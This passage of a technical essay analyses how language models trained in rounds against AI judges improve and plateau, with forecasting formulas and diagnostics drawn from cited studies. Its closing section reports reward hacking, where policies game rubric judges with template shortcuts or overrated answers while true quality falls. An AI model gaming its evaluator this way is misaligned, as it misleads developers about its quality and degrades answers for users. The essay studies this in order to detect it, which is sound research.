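$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\Big(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\Big).$$

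This is the fixed-share rule in continuous time, with $f = 1 - e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)}$ per epoch. For one billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated a decay rate of 0.244, so each epoch closed about 22% of the remaining gap.

Suppose the solver starts at 50 and the verifier at 40, where lower is better, with $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 1$ and $b = 0$. In the limit, both reach 35, which is better than the verifier's starting level. The picked answers come from the policy's own samples, so they improve as the policy does.

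The straight line is the weak point of the derivation because it can match the early epochs well and still put the limit in the wrong place. By assumption, $E$ is zero only when the gap is zero, but the line reaches zero at a gap of $b/k$. Suppose the true driving force were $G^2$. The line that touches it at the starting gap gives $b/k = G_0/2$, so the formula forecasts that the gap will stop closing halfway. The gap would actually keep closing towards zero, and the solver's total improvement would be twice the forecast.

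### How well the exponential fits

Sun and colleagues tested the mathematical model on four small language models, three from Microsoft's Phi family and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained each for ten epochs, mainly on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The judge either marked each answer true or false or gave it a quality score between 0 and 1. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.9 for both datasets and both scoring methods. Over the ten epochs, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

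Those figures are for the training questions. The fits also used measurements from the whole run, so they show that an exponential can describe ten completed epochs, which is easier than forecasting the last five from the first five. The researchers suggest fitting the first few epochs to decide how long to train, but such a forecast is as fragile as the three-score estimate.

A more specific test checked whether the previous gap helped predict how fast the current gap was closing. It made no significant difference in 15 of 16 comparisons. This supports a rule in which progress depends only on the current gap, although the test could have missed a modest effect because each run had only about 20 checkpoints.

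The larger problem is that uncertainty doesn't measure quality. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no uncertainty. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with a correlation of −0.98 for Phi-4-mini on MATH. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, however, the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. That model and Phi-3-mini both began to lose accuracy after several epochs while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suspect that the judge had picked wrong answers in which the model was confident. For such a run, the fitted limit describes the model's final confidence, which could be far from its final accuracy.

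### Does a larger initial gap lead to a better policy?

The model implies that a larger initial gap leads to a better final solver. Whether this supports upgrading to a stronger judge depends on what stays fixed when the gap grows.

The proof in the paper's appendix holds the solver's starting level fixed, so a larger gap means a better verifier, which is the case that matters for upgrading the judge. Each extra point of gap lowers the solver's final uncertainty by $\alpha/(\alpha-\beta)$ points, or 1.5 points with the invented numbers.

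The main text gives a different figure, $\beta/(\alpha-\beta)$, which follows if the verifier's starting level is fixed and the solver starts out worse. With the verifier still at 40, a solver that starts at 60 instead of 50 would finish at 30 instead of 35. It's hard to believe that making a policy worse before training would make it better afterwards. The model implies this because it assumes that both solver and verifier improve faster when the gap is wider, and that nothing else changes. Both versions also hold $k$ and $b$ fixed, although these describe a line drawn at the initial gap and would normally change with it.

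The corollary also does not rank different models by their gaps. Sun and colleagues note that the Phi models start with smaller gaps than the Llama models, yet the formula gives the Phi models better final levels because their initial uncertainty is also lower.

### Does the share stay constant?

The fixed-share formula assumes that $f$ is constant, $C$ doesn't move, quality never falls, and equal steps on the scale represent equal gains. The first assumption fails even in the simple filtering example, where the policy closes 39%, then 44%, then 47% of the remaining distance to its 90% ceiling. Putting its scores after zero, one and two rounds into the formula gives a ceiling of about 98%. The example has no measurement noise, so the whole error comes from fitting the wrong curve. Using the scores after one, two and three rounds instead lowers the estimate to about 92%.

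The share rises because filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer. When the judge is twice as likely to pass a correct answer as a wrong one, a round closes $p/(1+p)$ of the distance to 100%, where $p$ is current accuracy. That share is 5% when accuracy is 5%, 38% when it is 60%, and nearly half when it is close to 100%. A policy that starts at 5% therefore rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%, gaining more each round. Estimating $f$ from three scores in that stretch would give a negative value and no meaningful ceiling.

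Other update rules slow down much more near the end. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analysed a policy that chooses between two answers and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of three samples. If $p$ is the probability of one answer, its log-odds change on average at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The share of the remaining distance closed per step is therefore proportional to $p^2(1-p)(2p-1)$. This share is 2.7 times as large at $p = 0.8$ as at $p = 0.6$, but by $p = 0.99$ it has dropped to a third of its value at 0.6. Late in such a run, the fixed-share formula would underestimate the limit.

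The share also differs between easy and hard tasks. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes training a model on its own answers that passed an automatic check. Averaged over four runs, the percentage of tasks the model could solve within eight attempts rose by 7.2 points and then 1.9 on easy tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on hard ones. These gains imply an $f$ of 0.74 for the easy tasks and 0.45 for the hard ones.

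Averaging over such tasks makes the estimated ceiling too low. Suppose half the prompts have an $f$ of 0.6 and half an $f$ of 0.1, and each half has 20 points to gain. The average gain is 7 points in the first round and 3.3 in the second, so the formula estimates a total gain of 13 points instead of 20. The estimate is too low because the early gains come mostly from the fast prompts, while the slow ones produce most of the later improvement. A developer can reduce this error by fitting each type of task separately, but each fit then uses fewer prompts and is noisier.

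### Moving ceilings, declines and scales

The second premise, a fixed ceiling, holds only if the judge and the rest of the training setup stay the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If a developer made such a change between the second and third rounds, the three scores would belong to two different curves. The ceiling can also move if the policy judges its own answers, because every update then changes the judge.

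The formula cannot represent a decline. For the policy in the filtering example that peaks at 97.1% after two rounds, the first three scores give an estimated ceiling of 97.2%. This is very close to the true peak, but the formula implies that further rounds at worst waste money, when in fact they lower accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real training when a policy was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote.

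The choice of scale matters most near 100%. Suppose the odds of a correct answer double each round, from 4 to 8 to 16. Accuracy goes from 80% to 88.9% to 94.1%, and the formula gives an impossible ceiling of 101.6%. The two gains are equal in log-odds and show no sign of a ceiling below 100%. The choice hardly matters near 50%. Converting 50%, 60% and 66% to log-odds, applying the formula and converting back gives a ceiling of 75.3%, compared with 75% on the original scale.

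### Why shrinking gains are weak evidence

Any score with a maximum forces gains to shrink eventually. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out the argument for a quality score $V$ that can't exceed 1. If round $t$ adds at least $\eta_t$ on average, and each $\eta_t$ is positive, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0,$$

where $V_0$ is the starting score. A policy at 50% has at most 50 points left to gain, so it can have no more than five rounds that add 10 points each. This holds for a perfect judge as well as a poor one. The argument doesn't require each gain to be smaller than the last, and it says nothing about a constant fraction.

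Their experiment shows that a constant fraction can easily appear for other reasons. Two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs. The researchers scored the repairs by running real tests, without an AI judge, and didn't change the models' weights. For the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029, which gives an $f$ of 0.56 from the first two gains and 0.57 from the last two. For the weaker Haiku, the gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033, and $f$ fell from 0.63 to 0.08. Sonnet's gains fit the formula almost perfectly, but part of the pattern may come from averaging across bugs, because solved bugs could add nothing more and the remaining ones were harder.

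Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found that the amount of code changed per commit tapered off during 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming. The same happened in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. So we can't identify the cause of a slowdown from the shape of its curve.

A good fit doesn't settle where the ceiling is, either. Khatri and colleagues used a different curve that also levels off:

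$$R(x) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (x_{\text{mid}}/x)^B}.$$

Here $R(x)$ is the score after an amount of compute $x$, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. At $x_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Near the top, this curve closes a fixed share of the gap with each doubling of compute, whereas the fixed-share formula does so with each additional round. Under the fixed-share formula with $f = 0.4$, going from 90% to 99% of the possible gain takes about 4.5 more rounds, however many came before. Under the $R(x)$ curve with $B = 1$, it takes another ten times the compute used so far.

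The scores 50, 60 and 66 are compatible with either curve, and nearly compatible with a logarithm that has no ceiling:

| Curve | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, $f = 0.4$ | 60 | 66 | 69.6 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 75 |
| Khatri and colleagues' curve, $B = 1$, midpoint at round 3 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 75 | 80.8 | 90 |
| $50 + 10\log_2(1+n)$ | 60 | 65.8 | 70 | 75.8 | 84.6 | None |

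After three rounds the curves differ by less than half a point, far below the usual measurement error, but their ceilings differ by 15 points. The logarithmic curve would reach 100% at round 31, so it can't hold indefinitely, but it could describe every round a developer can afford.

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a curve that levels off and a straight line in the logarithm of compute can both approximate the same training process over a limited stretch. When fitted to real runs, such curves predicted later performance better for some training data and tests than for others.

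Forecasts can work when the early part of the run is long and stable. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the unstable beginning, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that training methods that lead with little compute can fall behind with more. But their rewards came from checking final answers, so $A$ was a limit of the training method and not of an AI judge. Few developers who train against an AI judge have a run of that length to fit.

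### What the 2026 guarantees assume

Several theoretical papers from 2026 prove that training in rounds converges, sometimes at an exponential rate. Each result depends on a particular reward, so these proofs may not justify the fixed-share formula in general.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, assume that the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the policy already assigns to it. Their main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own most probable answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

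$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\; r^{-(T-1)}\right), \qquad r = \sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

$T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of samples in each. $c$ is the top answer's lowest probability at any stage, and $\gamma$ measures that answer's lead over the runner-up. $\kappa_0$ is large when the starting policy spreads its probability over many answers. Only the last term depends on the starting policy, and each round divides it by $r$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, $r$ is about 3.3.

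The theorem guarantees that the policy becomes more confident, but not that its answers are correct. Under such a reward, each ideal update raises every answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to sum to one. If the power is 2 and three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the leading answer rises to 66% after one update and 87% after two, whether it is right or wrong. Fu and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of why self-rewarding training succeeds. It can explain why a policy settles on an answer, but improvement also requires the most probable answers to be good, which the theorem doesn't assume.

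The reward in He and colleagues' theorem is 1 for an answer that agrees with the policy's majority vote and 0 otherwise. They prove that the policy ends up giving only the majority answer if that answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. They describe the convergence as geometric, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor. But an ideal update in their model multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so the factor is nearly constant only when the answer's probability is close to 100%. With $\beta = 1$, a round closes 51% of the distance when the probability is 60%, and close to 63% when it approaches 100%. The policy converges to the correct answer only if its initial majority answer was correct. When the researchers trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time and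 with a related confidence reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, make the opposite assumption about the reward. An external checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, and the policy learns from a limited number of accepted answers. A better policy gets more answers accepted, which gives it more to learn from in the next round. If accuracy after one round is $x$, the theory guarantees that accuracy after the next is, with high probability, at least

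$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{x - c_2/\sqrt{n}}}.$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of questions per round, and $\gamma$ is the largest share of questions on which the policy may do much worse than its average. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the class of models and on how certain the guarantee should be. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.05, $c_1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1, and the $c_2$ term is small enough to ignore. If the policy starts at 30% accuracy, the guaranteed accuracy is 77% after one round and 84% after two, and it barely changes after that.

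The lower bound on accuracy levels off below 100% even though the checker makes no mistakes, and it levels off at a higher value when each round includes more questions. This doesn't prove that real accuracy stops improving at the same point.

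## Telling an evaluator ceiling from other causes of a plateau

A developer can't tell from the shape of the curve why progress has slowed, so they have to examine the answers, the verdicts and the training data. The judge may have reached its limit, but the policy may also have exhausted its prompts or settled into giving the same answer every time. The training labels may have become less accurate, the policy may be failing to learn from accurate ones, or the test may have no room left to show improvement. A stronger judge would help with only some of these problems.

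### How soon gains stop

In 2024, Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters for several rounds on GSM8K. Each model answered the questions, reasoned about whether each answer was correct, and then learned from the answers it had accepted. The generation-verification gap, measured here as the accuracy gained by keeping only accepted answers, fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds at every size. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. Larger models didn't keep improving for longer, perhaps because each model judged its own answers, and a larger model's errors are harder to detect.

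In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw quality fall in the third round. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model already trained with DPO and continued training it on new answers each round. In one run, they prompted the model to grade answers from 0 to 5 and used the grades as rewards. In the other, they used the implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable the latest DPO training had made an answer. The table gives each policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. The forecast comes from applying the fixed-share formula to the first three scores.

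| Source of the rewards | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Forecast for round 3 | Actual round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own grades | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| Implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 20.6% |

The formula predicts another small gain in both runs, but the run with grades ended below its starting point. Chen and colleagues note that earlier self-rewarding methods had also reported gains for no more than three rounds.

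Results from 2026 look similar at first, but some runs have lasted longer. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, gains shrank in the second round even though an exact program checked every answer. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model for eight rounds to answer questions about images using Python tools. They report scores on four tests for rounds five to eight. Three peaked in round five or six, and the fourth was highest in round eight.

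The number of rounds is a poor basis for comparing these runs because the rounds differ in size. Yang and colleagues used at most 1,280 questions per round, while Chen and colleagues used 9,600 pairs of answers. Eight rounds in Yang's experiment therefore contained about as many training examples as one round in Chen's.

### The judge can no longer rank the answers

As the policy improves, obvious mistakes disappear, and the remaining differences between its answers may be too subtle for the judge. When Song and colleagues asked models to score answers from 1 to 10, 10 was the most common score for every model they examined. Chen and colleagues suspected that their 0-to-5 scale was too coarse to separate answers that were already good.

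Their two runs partly support that suspicion. After two rounds, the same model had gained almost six points more with the implicit reward than with its own grades. The better run also mixed in some of the original preference data, but it still reached 26.9% without that data, so the source of the rewards clearly affected how far training got. However, both runs declined in the third round, so coarse grades can't fully explain the drop.

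The most direct check is to measure the judge's accuracy on the policy's current answers. Chen and colleagues did this in the first round of a similar run with another model, using GPT-4o's preferences on 500 pairs of answers as the reference. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs (guessing would give 50%). A conventional reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. Evidently, a large training set doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank a particular policy's answers well.

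With 500 pairs, an agreement rate near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a developer who repeats the test every round with new answers could detect a drop of about six points.

A second check is to have the current judge and a stronger one each choose the best of several answers to the same prompts. People then decide whose choices are better, either by their own judgment or with an answer key. If the stronger judge's choices are clearly better, the policy is already producing good answers that the current judge misses.

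A generation-verification gap near zero doesn't by itself show that the judge caused the plateau. The gap also vanishes when all the answers to a prompt are right or all are wrong, because then no judge can improve the selection. In Song and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap fell nearly to zero after one round with one-word verdicts, sooner than with verdicts that included reasoning. This could easily be misread as a failure of the judge, but the one-word verdicts had started with a larger gap, 7.2 points against 4.1. They pushed accuracy on many questions towards 0% or 100% in a single step, so few questions still had a mix of right and wrong answers to select from.

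### The policy has exhausted its prompts

Chen and colleagues attributed their third-round drop instead to using the same prompts in every round. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. They trained two models on mathematics problems, treating the most common answer among a model's own samples as correct. Llama-3.1-8B received new problems in each round, while Mathstral-7B received the same set every round. The table shows their accuracy on MATH.

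| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new problems | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Mathstral-7B, same problems | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | – | – |

This comparison suggests that new prompts help, but it isn't controlled. Mathstral is a different model and started almost 12 points higher. Its drop of 0.4 points is also smaller than the standard error, about 0.7 points on a test of 5,000 questions. Jiao and colleagues used the repeated set for Mathstral because the collection that worked for Llama hadn't improved Mathstral. New problems help only if the policy can still learn something from them.

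A prompt stops being useful once every answer to it gets the same reward. Yang and colleagues therefore had their model try each question four times and discarded the ones it always or never got right. A developer can track the share of prompts that still produce both good and bad answers. They can also compare the policy's accuracy on its training prompts with its accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, to see whether it has learned particular problems instead of a general skill.

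The cleanest test requires one extra round of training. The developer runs the next round twice from the same checkpoint with the same judge, once with the old prompts and once with new ones. If only the new prompts bring a gain, the judge's feedback can still improve the model, and the developer can wait to replace the judge.

### The answers lose variety

Training on selected answers makes those answers more common and others rarer. Researchers often measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of solving each of two problems, and after training it always solves the first and never solves the second. Average accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, but pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Even a perfect judge can't help with the second problem now, because the policy no longer produces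 any correct answers to select.

Song and colleagues saw this pattern in their multi-round experiment, where pass@k rose from round to round for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. To find out why, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model again with two other judges. Variety didn't decline when an answer key did the judging, but it declined again when the judge was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model. Although that judge was ten times the policy's size, it accepted wrong answers to some questions, and variety declined because the policy concentrated on those answers.

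*Teacher-Free Self-Training* complicates this explanation, since variety declined there without any wrong verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs that transform text, such as turning a full name into initials, and an exact interpreter checked them. After two rounds of training on its own correct programs, the model solved more tasks than before with eight attempts but fewer with 64.

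| Tasks | Starting model, 8 attempts | Trained model, 8 attempts | Starting model, 64 attempts | Trained model, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts each, the starting model also did better than the trained one in all four independent training runs. Since the checker made no mistakes, upgrading it couldn't have helped. The experiment covers only one small model and two rounds, so longer training or another method might still extend what the model can solve.

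The same experiment shows that a developer has to measure variety in the trained model's answers, not just in the training data. In the training data, the number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1 between rounds. The decline in variety appeared only when the trained model attempted each test task many times.

Low variety at the start may also prevent gains. Yang and colleagues' method brought little improvement to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They suspect the earlier training was responsible because it had reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, from 0.75 to about 0.4. They didn't test this by restoring the variety, so it remains a conjecture.

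### Self-made labels become less accurate

Yang and colleagues' model also produced its own training questions. One copy examined an image and wrote a multiple-choice question with an answer, and a second copy earned a reward for giving the same answer. The first copy earned a higher reward for questions that the second copy could answer with tools but not without them. No person checked the answers.

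To investigate the decline in later rounds, the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, check the answers attached to the training questions. It judged 68.5% of them correct in the first round and 67.1% in the fourth, but only 58.7% in the fifth and 43.6% in the eighth. By then, the policy was earning rewards for wrong answers more often than right ones.

A fall of 25 points across samples of this size can't be due to chance, although part of it may come from the checker making more mistakes as the questions got harder. The evidence that worse labels caused the plateau is weaker. One of the clearest declines, from 78.5% to 72.3% between rounds six and seven, was on a visual search test with only 191 questions, so it amounts to 12 answers. Repeated material is an unlikely cause, because every round used new images.

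The way Yang and colleagues selected questions may have made the problem worse. They discarded questions where the model's answer matched the label in all four attempts. As the model improves, it will get more of the correctly labelled questions right every time, so more of these are discarded. Questions with wrong labels are more likely to stay in, since a capable model rarely matches a wrong label four times in a row.

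Labels don't always deteriorate. Jiao and colleagues also trained a model to write code, using tests whose expected outputs came from a majority vote among the model's own programs. They checked the tests against programs known to be correct. The share of valid tests rose from 62.7% in the first round to 66.8% in the second and then stayed level. They think that labels that stop improving can be enough to end progress, because the policy stops finding new correct solutions to the same problems.

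To catch this problem, a developer can have people or a stronger model check a few hundred training labels from every round. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, checking only the first round would not have revealed the drop in accuracy by the eighth. If accuracy is falling, a stronger judge could help by filtering out the wrong labels. Yang and colleagues used their stronger model only to measure the decline, so they can't say whether filtering would have restored progress.

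### The policy fails to learn from good feedback

Even accurate feedback doesn't help if the model doesn't act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4. After a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake and the model tried again, up to ten attempts in all. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer but was not allowed to reveal it. Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then more slowly, but stayed below the level the models would have reached by acting on all the good feedback.

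The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors Claude 3.7 still made at the end. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. One cause was that models often repeated answers they had already been told were wrong. When the researchers sampled 25 answers and excluded the ones already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

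The experiment tested revision without training, so it can't show that training plateaus have the same cause. Better feedback can still help a model that uses it imperfectly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed explanations, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

The equivalent failure in training is an update that doesn't reproduce the selected answers. A developer can detect it by comparing the accuracy of the selected answers with the trained policy's accuracy on the same prompts. Suppose the policy starts at 60%, the selected answers are 75% correct, and the trained policy reaches 62%. The judge selected answers that were much more accurate than the starting policy, so the developer should look at the learning rate, the number of training steps or the update method. Good training data also failed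 to produce a better policy in Rajput and colleagues' work, where the student got worse after fine-tuning on a stronger model's corrections.

### The test no longer shows improvement

A model may still be improving when its test scores level off. Mathstral's GSM8K score hardly moved over Jiao and colleagues' three rounds, going from 90.0% to 90.8%, 90.3% and then 90.4%. When scores are that high, faulty questions and strict formatting rules can cause a noticeable share of the remaining errors. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, up to 7% of the errors left at the end fell into a category that included ambiguous questions and correct answers in the wrong format.

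Learning the answer format can also inflate the first gain and make the next one look disappointing. After one round, Song and colleagues' two smaller models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had learned from. Training had taught them to put answers in the form the test required. A model can learn this only once, so the second gain would be smaller even if the judge were as useful as before.

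One check is to divide each gain by the distance between the previous score and a perfect one. On the easy tasks in *Teacher-Free Self-Training*, the first round closed about 13% of that distance and the second about 4%. On the hard tasks, the figures were roughly 8% and 5%. Progress slowed even by this measure, so nearness to a perfect score doesn't explain the slowdown. A harder test gives more direct evidence. If scores on it are still rising, the developer should replace the original test before spending money on the judge.

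### When a stronger judge would be pointless

A developer can combine several of these checks in one measurement. The policy writes eight answers to each of 500 prompts that it hasn't trained on, and the current judge and a stronger one each choose the best of the eight. Scoring the answers against an answer key then gives four percentages. The table shows invented results for four policies, all stuck at 60% accuracy.

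| All answers | Current judge's choices | Stronger judge's choices | Prompts with at least one correct answer | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 72% | 80% | The current judge |
| 60% | 61% | 62% | 63% | Too little variety in the answers |
| 60% | 72% | 73% | 80% | The update or the training prompts |
| 60% | 61% | 61% | 80% | An error that both judges miss |

Only the first result supports upgrading to this stronger judge. In the second, even a perfect judge could add just three points by choosing among the policy's answers. In the third, the current judge already selects well, but training on its choices doesn't improve the policy. In the fourth, a better judge could help a lot, but the one under consideration wouldn't.

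The last percentage is misleading for multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options include the correct answer 90% of the time. For tasks without an answer key, people can get the first three percentages by grading one random answer and the answer each of the two judges chose for every prompt, which takes a moderate amount of work.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training* shows why a judge adds less when the candidates vary less. In a separate part of the experiment, a trained judge chose among programs that had passed two visible examples, and its choices solved 9.1 percentage points more tasks than those of a simpler selection rule. In the two runs with a detailed breakdown, all of the gain came from tasks where the candidate programs gave different results on hidden examples. These were about 24% of tasks at the start, and their share fell as the policy trained, so the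 same judge could add less in later rounds.

Better labels can also speed up training without changing the final score. In the first round of Jiao and colleagues' coding experiment, one run used tests based on GPT-4o's programs, and 82% of those tests were valid. The other run used tests based on the policy's own programs, and 63% of those tests were valid. After that round, the first run scored 17.9% on a set of programming problems and the second scored 17.4%. Both then continued with self-made tests and additional problems, and both scored 19.1% after the third round.

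## When further optimization against a fixed judge lowers quality

When a developer keeps training a policy against an imperfect judge, its true quality often peaks and then falls. Researchers call it overoptimization when the judge's score still rises while true quality falls. Running a few more rounds after a plateau can therefore do more harm than wasting compute. If the developer trains past the peak, they end up with a worse policy than the one they already had.

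In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical questions, using gpt-4o-mini to judge each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and a gold-standard judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 difficult health questions from HealthBench. The gold-standard score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from gpt-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%. In a run on science questions, the gold-standard score peaked near step 200 and then fell further, by 21.5 points, to about 46%.

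Claude could be biased too. A constant bias would only move its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't turn a rise into a fall, but a bias that grew as the policy changed could. The researchers therefore also examined the answers and found that the policy had settled into template-like shortcuts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how much of the new reward was undeserved. It took the criteria that the judge had begun to mark as satisfied since the previous checkpoint and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With gpt-4o-mini judging medical answers, the rejected share rose from 39% early in training to 65%. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score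 was still rising at the final checkpoint.

Even that rise didn't guarantee better answers overall. When strong models compared answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the starting model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A gold-standard judge that uses the same criteria as the training judge can therefore miss a decline in overall quality.

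### Why quality falls

A judge's errors don't necessarily lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge who overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them in the correct order.

Random errors can also be harmless in this sense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a judge whose score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is on average 1 point above the mean in true quality. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

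Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of weakening the KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors in the judge's scores become rare. If they become rare fast enough and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score without improving in true quality, by occasionally giving a wildly overrated answer. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because the policy needs to change only a small share of its answers.

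Heavy tails can't be the only cause of overoptimization. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to have them. Liu and colleagues used judges that scored from 0 to 9, which rules out enormous scores, and still saw severe overoptimization with every judge that didn't reason before scoring. With larger judges of this kind, quality peaked higher and fell later, and a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

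Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy moves away from the answers on which the judge was accurate. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them. *Rubric Dropout* gives a similar example for fixed criteria. A policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. When the researchers randomly left out about half the criteria at each step, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4, while the peak rose by only 2.3 points.

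*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways quality can change as selection among sampled answers optimizes harder against a judge: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The paper's theorem allows at most one change of direction for any true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the good answers are exactly those that the judge ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. If we choose the top-scored answer, the chance that it is good rises from 40% with one sample to 60% with three, falls to 1% with 50, and rises again to 63% with 10,000. The theorem does hold for choosing the top-scored answer if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises.

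### The 2022 formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues were the first to fit formulas to the rise and fall. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold-standard judge. They used its preferences on 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then judged a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They optimized against each of these judges with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers from the unchanged starting policy and keeps the highest-scoring one.

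They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 samples. The gains in gold-standard score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

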